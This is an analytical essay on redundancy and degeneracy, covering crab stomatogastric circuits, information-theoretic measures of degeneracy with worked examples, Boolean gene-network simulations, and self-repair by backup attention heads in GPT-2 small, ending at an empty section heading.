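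When MCN1 is active, it releases a peptide that gradually builds up an electric current in LG until LG fires. LG's firing then inhibits the release of the peptide, so the current fades and LG falls silent. CabPK activates the same current, but here it only brings LG closer to firing, and a second current produces the burst. This second current recovers while another neuron inhibits LG, drives a rebound, and then switches off by itself. When Rodriguez electronically cancelled either current, the CabPK rhythm stopped.

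In *Perturbation-specific responses by two neural circuits generating similar activity patterns*, Powell, Marder and Nusbaum (2021) tested whether the two versions of the rhythm respond alike to the hormone CCAP and to GPR, a sensory neuron that responds to muscle stretch. CCAP made the two rhythms differ, even though it activated the same current in the same neuron in both. GPR acted through different synapses in each version but had comparable effects on both. An earlier report on the same rhythms, *Degenerate circuits use distinct mechanisms to respond similarly to the same perturbation*, gives the direction of each effect.

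| Perturbation | Rhythm driven by MCN1 | Rhythm driven by CabPK |
|---|---|---|
| Hormone (CCAP) | Slower, with longer protraction | Faster, with shorter retraction |
| Stretch sensor (GPR) | Slower, with longer retraction | Slower, with longer retraction |

In four preparations that Rodriguez recorded, a high dose of the hormone shortened the average CabPK cycle from 16.5 to 12.9 seconds, almost entirely by shortening retraction. The shared current's role in each rhythm can explain the opposite effects. It sustains LG's burst in the MCN1 rhythm, so more of it prolongs protraction, whereas in the CabPK rhythm it brings LG closer to its next burst. When Rodriguez added the current to LG in a computer model of the CabPK rhythm, retraction fell from 12.2 to 10.8 seconds.

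The hormone's dose also matters, so a full description of a perturbation has to include its strength. The MCN1 rhythm responds to a concentration about a thousand times lower than the CabPK rhythm needs. At a concentration that Rodriguez considers likely in a living crab, the hormone had no consistent effect on the CabPK rhythm. The two rhythms still diverge there, but only because the MCN1 rhythm responds and the CabPK rhythm doesn't.

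Paclet and Duprat conclude that the two circuits are degenerate with respect to the hormone and redundant with respect to the sensory input. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is harder to accept because the stretch sensor slows the two rhythms through different mechanisms. It slows the MCN1 rhythm by inhibiting MCN1's release of its peptide, and the CabPK rhythm by acting on the neurons that generate it. Powell and colleagues call the circuits degenerate in both cases, and conclude that degenerate circuits may respond similarly or differently to the same perturbation.

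Calling the circuits redundant in one context also makes the word less useful. The main reason to ask whether a backup is a copy is that copies share their weaknesses. These circuits don't share all of theirs, since the CabPK rhythm can continue without any activity in MCN1. Paclet and Duprat could answer that their judgment applies only to the sensory input, but then we couldn't infer from it whether the circuits would survive a different disturbance.

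Their comparison with solubility suggests that it is better to separate how the circuits work from how they respond to a perturbation. Salt dissolves in water and not in oil, but its composition is the same in both. Likewise, the two circuits generate the rhythm differently under either perturbation, but whether they diverge depends on which one is applied.

Even in this case, the number of circuits depends on the level of detail. Powell and colleagues write of distinct circuits, whereas *Degenerate circuits use distinct mechanisms to respond similarly to the same perturbation* describes the same circuit in two configurations. There is one circuit if we compare only cells and anatomical wiring, but two if we compare active currents and synapses. In practice, each configuration can produce the rhythm without the other's driving input, but both need LG, so neither is a backup if LG dies.

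### Whether divergence still concerns structure

If divergence alone determines whether elements are degenerate, the definition may no longer be about structure. *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* (Kocaoglu and Alexander, 2022), a study of simulated gene networks, explains "structurally different" as "performing a different function under normal conditions". On that reading, judging degeneracy means comparing what elements do in one context with what they do in another. This fits the yeast enzymes Sir2p and Hst1p, which normally have different functions. But it excludes the crab's circuits, which produce the same pattern under normal conditions and diverge only under the hormone.

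Divergence can be good evidence of a structural difference if the perturbation affects both elements in the same way. Two identical pumps on separate power supplies will behave differently if one supply fails, but they are still structurally identical. The hormone experiment avoids this problem because the hormone activated the same current in the same neuron in both circuits, so the different responses must come from differences in the rest of the mechanism.

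But divergence cannot replace structure in the definition. Two parts may work differently even if no one has found a context in which their effects differ, and two copies of the same part may have different effects because of where they are in the system. A definition based only on divergence would misclassify both pairs. It would also rule out the useful explanation that two circuits respond differently because their structures differ, since "their structures differ" would mean only that they respond differently.

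### Functional overlap

Many pairs of elements share one function but differ in others. Goaillard and Marder call this *functional overlap* in a 2021 review of ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a cell's membrane. According to Paclet and Duprat, Goaillard and Marder place most of the cases that others had described as redundant or degenerate in this category.

Yang and Prescott explain why the term "degeneracy" suits ion channels. Several types of channel affect how easily a neuron fires, and each type may also affect other properties of the cell. Three types might produce the same excitability in a ratio of 20:20:60 as in 50:50:0, which makes the two mixtures degenerate solutions. The channels overlap in their effect on excitability, but they aren't interchangeable, because replacing one with another could disturb a different property.

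How much two channels overlap in function can depend on whether both are present. The sodium channel Nav1.7 opens near the voltage at which a nerve impulse starts, so researchers usually credit it with helping to start the impulse. Another sodium channel, Nav1.8, opens at higher voltages and normally contributes only once the impulse is under way. Without Nav1.7, though, the starting voltage shifts into the range where Nav1.8 opens, so Nav1.8 can help start the impulse. The yeast enzyme Sir2p is a similar case.

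Functional overlap is a useful middle category between complete interchangeability and having nothing in common. It comes in degrees and can differ from one output to another. However, it may not be a separate relation from degeneracy. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* describes degeneracy itself as a partial functional overlap, and Edelman and Gally already allow degenerate elements to have different functions in other contexts. Paclet and Duprat keep the original two terms partly because their measure is meant to detect this combination of shared and separate effects.

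The term "functional overlap" also applies whether or not the two elements are copies of each other. Two identical neurons with partly different connections could overlap in some functions and not in others. The term is therefore a good way to describe what two elements do when nobody has yet compared their structures.

### Redundancy as the cost of an explanation

Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, use the same two words for something else. Active inference is a theory in which the brain has a model of the hidden causes of what it senses, and updates its beliefs about those causes as evidence arrives. Let P(s) be the probability it gives to a cause s before an observation, and Q(s) the probability afterwards. Sajid and colleagues define degeneracy as the entropy of the later beliefs:

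degeneracy = −Σ Q(s) log₂ Q(s).

Degeneracy is high when many different causes could still explain the outcome. Redundancy is the complexity cost of the explanation, meaning how far the beliefs had to move from where they started:

redundancy = Σ Q(s) log₂ [Q(s) / P(s)].

Separating the two parts of the logarithm gives

redundancy = cost − degeneracy, where cost = −Σ Q(s) log₂ P(s).

Their example is lifting a cup, which either hand could do. Suppose an observer knows only that someone lifted a cup, and thinks the left and right hands are equally likely both before and after learning this. The degeneracy and the cost are both 1 bit, so the redundancy is zero. If the observer then sees that it was the right hand, no uncertainty remains, so degeneracy falls to zero and redundancy rises to 1 bit. If the observer had given the right hand a probability of 0.9 from the start, perhaps because it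 was nearer to the cup, the redundancy after seeing it lift the cup would have been only about 0.15 bits.

Redundancy in this sense is a form of inefficiency, and the theory implies that the brain should minimise it. Sajid and colleagues say that it would be redundant to use both hands when one is enough. But for Edelman and Gally, an element can be redundant while it is an idle spare, and that spare may save the system. Sajid and colleagues agree with Paclet and Duprat that what is redundant in one context may not be in another.

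Defining degeneracy as an observer's uncertainty about which part produced an outcome may suit a theory of inference, but it can't show whether a backup is a copy or a different kind of part. If a robot has two identical grippers and the observer thinks each is equally likely to have lifted a cup, the degeneracy is 1 bit. It would also be 1 bit if the robot had a gripper and a hook and the observer was equally unsure.

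### One system or many

Researchers also use "degeneracy" when they compare separate systems that produce the same result. Bernard (2023), in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, gives the example of two simulated networks that fire in the same pattern even though their ion channels and synapses are very different. The networks model the pyloric rhythm, which a circuit in the crab's stomatogastric ganglion produces. Recordings from real animals also show the same rhythm despite structural differences between individuals.

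In a 2004 study that Paclet and Duprat discuss, Prinz and colleagues simulated about 20 million versions of the pyloric circuit and scored them against 15 criteria from biological recordings. About 400,000 versions (2%) met all the criteria, and their synaptic strengths varied by a factor of up to about 100. Paclet and Duprat point out that Prinz and colleagues ran each version in only one condition, so the simulations couldn't show whether circuits with the same rhythm would respond alike to a disturbance. In later work that Powell and colleagues describe, real pyloric circuits often responded reliably to disturbances in the normal range but broke down in different ways under extreme ones.

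Variation between crabs' circuits doesn't give any one crab a backup, since a crab can't use another's circuit if its own fails. But the variation matters for research, because an average over many animals may describe a circuit that none of them has.

The equivalent in machine learning is *solution degeneracy*. Paclet and Duprat describe a study by Huang and colleagues (2025) of recurrent neural networks, which feed their activity back into themselves. Huang and colleagues trained the networks separately, then compared pairs of them by their weights, their activity, and their errors on kinds of input absent from training. More demanding tasks made the networks' behaviour more similar but their weights more different. Paclet and Duprat regard the errors on new kinds of input as the relevant comparison. Differences in weights and activity show how far apart two solutions are, but not whether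 they would behave differently in another context.

These comparisons measure variation across a group of networks, so they are undefined for a single network. Two networks might solve a task in different ways even if neither contains a part that can stand in for another. Nearly identical networks might all contain the same two parts that can compensate for each other. Solution degeneracy would then be low, even though every network had degeneracy inside it.

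### A test in three steps

A test of whether two elements in one system are degenerate should require evidence about both their structure and their behaviour.

1. Establish the same output. The researcher names the output, the context and the tolerance, and shows that each element can produce that output without relying on the other.
2. Specify a structural difference. The researcher states in advance what counts as an element and which features count as its structure. The description must be fine enough that elements with the same description have the same effect. It is not enough to say that the two elements are not exactly alike.
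3. Find divergence elsewhere. The researcher applies the same change to both elements and finds a context in which their effects differ. The evidence is strongest if the structural difference explains why.

Elements that fail the first step are neither redundant nor degenerate with respect to that output. Elements that have the same output and no structural difference at the stated grain are redundant at that grain. If they differ in structure but nobody has found a context in which their outputs differ, they meet Edelman and Gally's definition of degeneracy, but there is no evidence yet that the structural difference protects the system better than a copy would.

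The crab's two circuits pass all three steps if active currents count as structure. They produce the same chewing pattern, different currents generate LG's bursts, and the hormone changes their rhythms in different ways. An experimenter who had tried only the stretch sensor would have missed this last difference, so failing to find a difference tells us little unless a wide range of contexts was tested.

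## Measuring redundancy and degeneracy with mutual information

The three-step test classifies two elements at a time and requires a new experiment for each context. In 1999, Tononi, Sporns and Edelman proposed measures of the redundancy, R, and degeneracy, D, of a whole system. Both are in bits and depend only on how groups of elements affect an output, so nobody has to decide whether two elements have the same structure.

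That is convenient for systems whose parts are hard to compare, but it has a drawback. In examples small enough to work out by hand, R roughly tracks redundancy, but D is a less reliable measure of degeneracy. Exact copies can score high on D, and a system built from copies can have the same D as one in which no two elements are alike.

### Why the measures begin with noise

Mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot distinguish causes from effects in a recording of a circuit with feedback. In the spinal circuit that Paclet and Duprat discuss, for example, motor neurons drive the muscles, and sensors in the muscles send signals back.

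Tononi, Sporns and Edelman create variation by injecting random noise into a chosen subset of elements. They then calculate the mutual information between that subset and the output, written MI^P, where P stands for perturbation. They repeat this for other subsets, always with noise of the same variance, so that no subset looks more influential only because it received more noise. The noise in each element is uncorrelated with the noise in the others. With correlated noise, two elements could seem to overlap in their effects only because they received the same disturbance.

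The rest of the system must also have no variance of its own. Kocaoglu and Alexander note that the mutual information between such a system and the output is zero before anyone injects noise. Any mutual information measured afterwards must therefore come from the injected noise.

Suppose a hidden driver sends the same random bit to an element A and to the output, while A has no effect on the output. A recording would show 1 bit of mutual information between A and the output. If the driver is inactive and noise sets A's bit at random, the output never changes, and MI^P is correctly zero. But if the driver stays active and the noise flips A's bit only a quarter of the time, A still matches the output three times in four. MI^P is then about 0.19 bits, although A still has no effect on the output. Paclet and Duprat write that any change in the output "can only be attributed to the perturbed subset",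 but this is true only if the system has no activity of its own.

### The two formulas

Let X be a system of n elements and O its output. Redundancy is the sum of what the elements carry about the output when perturbed one at a time, minus what they carry when perturbed all together:

R = Σᵢ MI^P(Xᵢ; O) − MI^P(X; O).

This is the same subtraction as for the two colleagues who report one coin flip, where the excess was 1 bit.

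Degeneracy takes in subsets of every size:

D = Σₖ [⟨MI^P(S; O)⟩ₖ − (k/n) MI^P(X; O)], with k running from 1 to n.

The angle brackets mean an average over all subsets S that contain k elements. The other term is a straight line, which shows how much information k elements would carry if the elements divided the total evenly, with no overlap. Half of them would then carry half of the total. When half of them carry more than that on average, the difference adds to D. On a graph of information against subset size, D is roughly the area between the curve of averages and the line. The number of subsets doubles with every added element, so exact calculation is practical only for small systems.

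An equivalent formula is easier to interpret:

D = ½ Σₖ ⟨MI^P(S; O) + MI^P(X∖S; O) − MI^P(X; O)⟩ₖ.

Here X∖S is every element outside S. Each term splits the system into two groups and computes their overlap, which is the sum of the information each group carries when perturbed by itself, minus the information they carry together. D is half the sum of the average overlaps at each group size. The two formulas agree because, as S grows from one element to n, the other group goes through the same sizes in reverse.

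*A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy* (Albert, DasGupta and colleagues, 2011) describes D as an average but prints a plain sum over all subsets, which makes the result far too large. *Entropy, Mutual Information, and Systematic Measures of Structured Spiking Neural Networks* (Li and Li, 2019) divides each term by the number of subsets of that size, as the average requires.

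### Four elements with two random bits each

An example system has four elements, each holding two bits. Noise sets the bits of a perturbed element at random, and an unperturbed element holds two zeros. When several elements write to the same output bit, the output is the *exclusive-or* of what they write, which is 1 if an odd number of them write a 1 and 0 otherwise. A zero does not change an exclusive-or, so unperturbed elements do not affect the output.

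If four elements each write to two separate output bits, the output has eight bits. If they all write to the same two bits, they are exact copies, and any one of them can set the whole output. In an intermediate case, the elements share four output bits arranged in a ring. Element 1 writes bits 1 and 2, element 2 writes bits 2 and 3, element 3 writes bits 3 and 4, and element 4 writes bits 4 and 1. Each element shares one bit with each neighbour, so neighbours overlap without being copies.

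The table shows the average MI^P for subsets of each size.

| Arrangement | One element | Two | Three | All four | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate output bits | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Same two output bits | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Ring of four output bits | 2 | 3.33 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.33 |

In the ring, four of the six pairs are neighbours and each cover three output bits, while the two opposite pairs each cover all four. The average for pairs is therefore (4 × 3 + 2 × 4)/6, or 3.33 bits. The straight line for the ring runs 1, 2, 3, 4, so D is 1 + 1.33 + 1 + 0 = 3.33. For the copies, the line runs 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, so D is 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 3. Without averaging over subsets of the same size, the copies would have scored 14.

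R puts the systems in the expected order, from no overlap to complete overlap. D is highest for the ring, which also seems right, since its elements share some effects but not others. But D is almost as high for the copies, which should not be degenerate at all under Edelman and Gally's definitions.

### What exact copies score

The copies' score is no accident of the example. Suppose that n exact copies carry the same M bits about the output. Every subset then carries M bits, whatever its size, and

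D = Σₖ (M − kM/n) = M(n − (n + 1)/2) = M(n − 1)/2.

This is also the maximum D for a given M, provided that no subset carries more information about the output than the whole system does, because then no average in the formula can exceed M. Exact copies are therefore as degenerate as the measure allows for the information they carry. The copies in the table carry 2 bits and reach their maximum of 3. The ring carries 4 bits, so its maximum is 6, and its D is little more than half of that.

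The ring therefore scored higher on D only because it carries more information in total. Four copies that each hold four bits and write them all to the same four output bits carry as much in total as the ring, and they score 6 to its 3.33. Copies rank low on D only when their total information is small.

Paclet and Duprat reach a different conclusion by rewriting D in terms of R:

D = Σₖ [(k/n) R(X; O) − ⟨R(S; O)⟩ₖ].

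In their view, small groups of simple copies overlap as much as the whole system's overlap would predict. The two terms would then cancel "entirely", and a fully redundant system would not be degenerate. We can test this on the copies in the table. R is 6 for these copies, so the predicted overlap for groups of one to four is 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6 bits. The actual overlap is 0, 2, 4 and 6 bits. The differences add up to 3 bits again, so the two terms do not cancel.

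The terms cannot cancel at every size. A single element has nothing to overlap with, so its own R is zero in any system and the difference at k = 1 is R/n. When R is positive, D can be zero only if larger groups contribute negative amounts, and groups of copies never contribute negative amounts.

A weaker, related statement does hold if each element added to a group brings, on average, no more new information than the one before it, as in all three arrangements above. D then cannot be less than R/2, which is always its value for exact copies. So copies have the lowest D possible for their R, though they also have the highest D possible for their M. Comparing D with R, unlike looking at D alone, therefore gives some grounds for calling the copies less degenerate than the ring, whose D of 3.33 is well above half of its R.

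### Overlap with one partner or with several

Even comparing D with R does not distinguish copies from different parts. If elements 1 and 2 both write output bits 1 and 2, and elements 3 and 4 both write bits 3 and 4, the four elements form two pairs of exact copies. Two of the six possible pairs carry 2 bits and the other four carry 4 bits, for an average of 3.33. Any three elements carry 4 bits, and so do all four. The averages match the ring's at every subset size, so R is again 4 and D is again 3.33.

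The two systems respond differently to damage. Losing elements 1 and 2 removes half of the paired system's output, while losing any two elements of the ring removes at most a quarter of its output. The six possible pairs of elements carry 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 and 4 bits of information in the paired system, and 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 bits in the ring. D uses only the averages, which are equal for the two systems.

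Private effects do not change R or D either. If each of the four copies that share two output bits also gets an output bit of its own, the copies become different parts with a common function, which is close to what most biologists mean by degeneracy. R is still 6 and D is still 3. Paclet and Duprat interpret a high D as a sign that elements look alike from afar while each "keeps a share of its own", but D does not rise here when each element gains such a share.

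In systems of this kind, an output bit contributes to the measures according to how many elements can write it. A subset carries nothing about the bit only if it contains none of the writers. Averaging over subsets shows that a bit with m possible writers among n elements adds m − 1 to R, and adds

(n + 1)(m − 1) / (2(m + 1))

to D. With four elements, a bit contributes 0 to D if it has one writer, 0.83 if it has two, 1.25 if it has three and 1.5 if it has four. A second writer adds far more than a fourth one. D is therefore higher when the same amount of overlap extends over many output bits than when it is concentrated on a few. That is a real property of a system, and probably a useful one, but the elements that overlap may be copies or may not.

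The effect is stronger in larger systems. Ten copies that each write the same two bits have R = 18 and D = 9. A ring of ten elements has R = 10 and D = 18.3, as do five pairs of copies.

### What the 1999 simulations found

Tononi, Sporns and Edelman tried the measures on abstract neural networks with weighted connections. Kocaoglu and Alexander report that in a network with no connections, the average information rose in a straight line with subset size. D was therefore zero, as it is for the four elements with separate outputs. In connected networks, the curve could rise above the line before meeting it again when the subset included the whole system. Later simulations with more realistic neurons produced the same shape.

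The case most relevant to copies is a network in which every unit was connected to every other. According to Paclet and Duprat, it had high overlap and low D, because its units all influenced the output in the same way and none had an independent effect. This probably doesn't contradict the ceiling result, though it appears to. When every unit affects the output in the same way, the output as a whole can vary in few ways, so the total information is small. For this reason, the ten copies above have nearly twice the ring's R and half its D, even though they are at their ceiling and the ring is not.

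The simulations compare networks whose elements all received noise of the same variance. In these networks, making the elements more alike also reduces the information they can jointly convey, and D falls. The simulations do not show that D falls to zero when the elements are copies of one another.

Li and Li's results fit this interpretation. They calculate that D is positive for a fully synchronised network, in which two input populations and one output population always do the same thing. They give the value of D as H, the entropy of one population, but their own weighted formula gives H/2, as does M(n − 1)/2 for two copies.

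They also simulated part of the visual cortex, with three populations of 400 neurons as the input and one as the output. They counted each population's spikes in windows of 5 milliseconds and sorted the counts into six categories, the highest being 100 or more. Stronger connections between the layers generally raised D. Past a certain strength, the neurons fired so rapidly that nearly every count fell in the top category, which hid the differences between counts. The sorted counts then had almost no entropy, so the measured M fell sharply and D dropped to a very small value. Someone who saw only the low D might have wrongly concluded that the populations had become independent.

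The dependence on M also complicates Paclet and Duprat's proposed use of the measure. They would calculate D twice for a spinal circuit, first with muscle activation as the output and then with the resulting movement. Because many patterns of activation produce the same movement, they expect D to be higher for movement. They take the gap to show what the muscles and skeleton add, and regard a negative gap as a sign of error.

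A negative gap is possible without any error. Suppose the circuit is the four copies that share two output bits, and those two bits are the activation. D is then 3. If the movement depends on only one of the bits, M falls from 2 to 1 and D falls to 1.5. The gap can also be positive. If four elements have separate outputs and the limb combines them by exclusive-or into the same two bits, D rises from 0 to 3. Discarding detail from an output can create overlap, but it also leaves less information to overlap, and which effect is larger depends on the circuit.

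### Degeneracy and complexity

Complexity in this literature has a specific meaning, which Tononi, Sporns and Edelman had introduced in 1994 in *A measure for brain complexity*. A system is complex if small groups of its elements are nearly independent while the system as a whole is not. The definition uses total correlation, the amount by which the elements' separate entropies exceed their joint entropy:

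TC(X) = Σᵢ H(Xᵢ) − H(X).

*Generalized decomposition of multivariate information* gives complexity in the form

C = Σₖ [(k/n) TC(X) − ⟨TC(S)⟩ₖ],

and describes how it behaves as the elements become more closely linked. It is low when they are independent, rises as they begin to interact, and is low again when they all move together.

This is Paclet and Duprat's version of D with total correlation in place of R. If the output were a complete record of the system's state, the information that a group carries about the output would be the group's entropy, and the formula for D would become the formula for C. The same arithmetic would then apply to copies, so a system of n synchronised elements with an entropy of H bits has a complexity of H(n − 1)/2. This is above zero but low compared with what a more varied system can reach.

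We should therefore expect some association between the two measures, given how Tononi and colleagues built them. Whitacre reports in *Degeneracy* that in the 1999 simulations, every increase in degeneracy came with a large increase in complexity. Complexity was low both when the neurons fired independently and when firing was strongly correlated throughout the population. Whitacre bases the link between degeneracy and complexity on these simulations, and adds that Tononi and colleagues considered it relevant to complex systems in general.

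Li and Li prove that degeneracy (D) can never exceed complexity (C). They split the input elements into two groups, A and B. The overlap in the information A and B carry about the output equals the mutual information between A and B, minus the mutual information that remains between them once the output is known. The subtracted term cannot be negative, so the overlap cannot exceed the mutual information between A and B. Summing this inequality over all the ways of splitting the elements gives D ≤ C. *Systematic Measures of Biological Networks, Part II* (2016) also states as a theorem that high degeneracy always yields high complexity.

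The proof requires all the quantities to come from one joint distribution, as they do when a researcher records a system running undisturbed. The 1999 version of D takes each quantity from a different experiment, with noise in different elements, so the inequality can fail. In the four-element examples, no element affects another and the injected bits are independent, so the total correlation is zero for every group and C is zero, but D is 3 for the copies and 3.33 for the ring. Elements can have overlapping effects on an output even when they are independent of each other.

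### Why R is redundancy minus synergy

Two elements can also jointly carry information that neither carries alone, which is called synergy. For example, if a safe opens only when two keys are turned together, turning one key alone doesn't reveal whether the pair would open it.

Synergy complicates R because it affects the subtraction in the opposite direction from overlap. *Quantifying multivariate redundancy with maximum entropy decompositions* (2017) describes how to split the information that two elements, A and B, carry about an output into four parts: what both carry (redundancy), what only A carries, what only B carries, and what they carry only in combination (synergy). In these terms,

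information in A = redundancy + unique to A,

information in B = redundancy + unique to B,

information in both = redundancy + unique to A + unique to B + synergy.

Adding the information in A to the information in B counts the redundancy twice and leaves out the synergy. Subtracting the information in A and B together then leaves the redundancy minus the synergy. Paclet and Duprat, citing Barrett (2015), warn that an R of zero may mean either that the elements have no redundancy or that their redundancy and synergy are equal.

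An AND gate, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, shows how easily this can happen. If both inputs rest at 0, noise in one alone never changes the output, so each single MI^P is zero. Noise in both makes the output 1 a quarter of the time, which gives an MI^P of 0.81 bits, so R is −0.81. If each of the two input elements also has a second, independent random bit, and a second output bit is the exclusive-or of those two bits, that output bit adds 1 to R. The total is then 0.19, so a system with a full bit of overlap appears to have almost none.

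D has the same problem because it consists of overlaps at different sizes. For two elements, D always equals R/2, so it is −0.41 for the AND gate.

The resting state can even change the sign. If the inputs of the AND gate rest at 1 instead of 0, the output follows whichever input receives the noise. Each single MI^P is 1 bit, noise in both still gives 0.81 bits, and R is +1.19. The gate is the same, but its inputs have gone from synergistic to redundant because of the value they hold when nobody is disturbing them. (One input now carries more than both together, so the condition for the ceiling fails. D is 0.59, above the ceiling of 0.41.)

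Exclusive-or is a standard example of synergy, because neither input alone carries any information about the output when both vary at random. An ordinary recording would give a balance of −1, but the 1999 procedure gives +1, because it holds one input still while it perturbs the other. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how well an observer could infer the output from one element when everything varies. The second measures whether one element can control the output when the other is at rest, which is closer to what matters when a part fails.

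No combination of ordinary mutual information terms can separate redundancy from synergy without an additional definition of what it means for two elements to carry the *same* information. Albert and colleagues also object that R is only a number and does not identify the redundant elements, which someone would need to know to decide which parts a network can function without.

### Cutting connections in Boolean networks

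Kocaoglu and Alexander tested D on networks that resemble simple models of gene regulation. Each network had ten nodes that were either on or off, and each node's next state depended on one or two others through rules such as AND, OR and exclusive-or. Five of the ten nodes, chosen at random, served as the output. They perturbed a node by giving it a 25% chance of flipping at each step.

They then removed all the incoming connections of randomly chosen nodes, and in some runs the outgoing ones as well. D rose with the number of nodes cut off. It should have fallen, because the nodes were losing the means to affect one another, and the 1999 networks without connections had a D of zero.

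The researchers suspected that the cause was the isolated nodes, which stay in one state unless someone perturbs them. A node may be constant because nothing reaches it or because the system holds its output steady against disturbance, and they argue that the measure does not distinguish these cases. This can only be part of the explanation, because a constant node has no entropy, so it shares no information with anything and cannot raise MI^P by itself. But the problem went away when they gave every node a 5% chance of flipping, whether or not it was in the perturbed subset. D then fell as more connections were cut and was lowest when none were left.

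However, with random flips outside the perturbed subset, the system is no longer quiet. A node that flips by itself can affect both the perturbed subset and the output, as the hidden driver did. The random flips made D respond sensibly to damage in these networks, but they also weakened the grounds for interpreting D as a measure of cause and effect.

D was largest when the researchers perturbed about half of the nodes, especially in networks where they had cut around 20% of the connections. They suggest that some combination of damage and perturbation may best reveal a network's ability to recover. The location of the peak is weak evidence for that, because a peak in the middle can come from the way D counts overlap. A ring of n elements has no capacity to recover or reorganise, yet its average information for subsets of size k exceeds the straight line by k(n − k)/(n − 1), which is always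 largest at half the elements.

Some individual networks also gave negative values, although the averages over many networks were positive. Kocaoglu and Alexander leave the biological meaning of these negative values open. One likely source is synergy, since some of the nodes followed AND rules. Another is that Kocaoglu and Alexander perturbed only one subset in each network. A subset that happens to have little influence on the output will fall below the line even if the network's average subset lies above it.

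## What transformers do when a component is removed

A transformer is easier to experiment on than a yeast cell or a crab's ganglion. Researchers know every connection in it, can set any component's output to any value, and can then rerun the model on the same sentence. When they removed components that clearly helped to produce an answer, the answer often changed much less than they expected. This happened because the outputs of later components also changed and made up for part of the loss, an effect called *self-repair*.

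Several mechanisms can compensate for a removed component. Sometimes another component takes over its job. Sometimes a component that had been lowering the answer's score lowers it less, or the normalisation step scales up what remains. Only a component that takes over the job can be redundant or degenerate with the removed one, because both definitions require the two to produce the same output.

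### How GPT-2 small finds the indirect object

The first known case of self-repair came from the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which a model completes a sentence containing two names. The answer is "Mary" if "John" occurs twice. A program could solve the task by listing the names, discarding the repeated one and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small does roughly this with a circuit of 26 attention heads. Heads are labelled by layer and then by number, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, and the layers run from 0 to 11.

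The circuit works in three steps. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has appeared before, and where. At the end of the sentence, four heads in layers 7 and 8 pick up this information and pass it to later heads, which attend less to "John" as a result. Three *name-mover heads* (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

On average, the name movers gave the correct name 0.59 of their attention. To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five tokens the head promoted most in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, which Wang and colleagues call *negative name movers*, also attend to names but lower the names' logits.

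The name movers were found with path patching, which runs the model on an ordinary sentence but replaces one head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names. The replacement applies only along chosen paths. Choosing those that reach the logits without passing through another head isolates the head's *direct effect*. Its *total effect* also includes how later heads respond.

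The circuit had several heads of each type, so Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to check for others they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching on the damaged model, heads that had previously contributed little had a direct effect on the answer. They called the eight with the largest effects *backup name movers*. Four closely resembled the name movers, and the other four behaved differently.

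### Where the missing contribution comes from

Gong and colleagues measured the handover in 2026. They replaced the name movers' outputs with zero, whereas Wang and colleagues had used averages. The logit difference fell by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. Gong and colleagues also calculated how much each group of heads contributed directly to the difference, and the row for the rest of the network in this table is the remainder.

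| Source | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |
| Rest of the network | +0.26 | +0.22 | −0.04 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

If nothing else had changed, the logit difference would have dropped to about 0.05, leaving the model with almost no preference between the names. Gong and colleagues credit the eight backups with preventing this. By their figures, though, the backups supplied only about half of the compensation. The other 133 heads, which include the two negative name movers, supplied slightly more than the backups did.

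To test whether the answer depends on the rise in the backups' contribution, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again and froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not respond. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a wide spread. The drop from freezing the backups is about half of the 1.11 by which their contribution had risen, probably because other components partly compensated for the freeze as well.

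Removing both groups gives stronger evidence. When the three name movers and eight backups are removed one at a time, the reductions in logit difference add up to 0.67. Removing all eleven together reduces it by 1.30, or 1.9 times as much. For eleven random heads, the joint reduction is about the same as the sum of the separate ones. Dean and colleagues looked for the same pattern in pairs of yeast genes.

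About half of the logit difference remains when all eleven heads are removed, so the list of backups is probably incomplete. Gong and colleagues found five dormant name movers using only measurements from the intact model, and two of them (11.1 and 11.6) were not on the original list.

Other parts of the circuit are less protected against removal. Removing the heads in layers 7 and 8 that steer attention away from "John" reduced the logit difference by 1.31, and removing one of the groups that detect the repeated name reduced it by 1.34. Each reduction is more than four times the reduction from removing the name movers, even though those are the heads that write the answer.

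### Two of the eight backups cannot respond

A head can respond only to losses in earlier layers, so the positions of the eight backups and the removed heads determine which responses are possible.

| Backup heads | Removed heads whose loss they can respond to |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 9.7 | None |
| 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10 | 9.6 and 9.9 |
| 11.2, 11.9 | 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 |

Heads 9.0 and 9.7 therefore write exactly the same vectors whether or not the name movers are present. They could still appear on the list because Wang and colleagues ranked heads by their direct effect after the removal, not by how much that effect had grown. The direct effect can change a little even if the head's output does not, because later MLPs and the final normalisation act on a different residual stream. At most, these two heads compensate passively, like a surviving yeast gene whose normal activity is enough.

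Freezing 9.0 and 9.7 at their intact outputs changes nothing, so the whole effect of 0.57 must come from freezing the other six backups. Gong and colleagues also report that the size of the backups' outputs rose by 15% after the removal. If that is a simple average over eight heads, two of which cannot change, the outputs of the other six rose by 20% on average.

Head 10.6 is a clear example of a backup that does respond. In the intact model, it puts 0.29 of its attention on the correct name but contributes only 0.07 to the logit difference. After the name movers are removed, it contributes 0.21.

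### Taking over and erasing less

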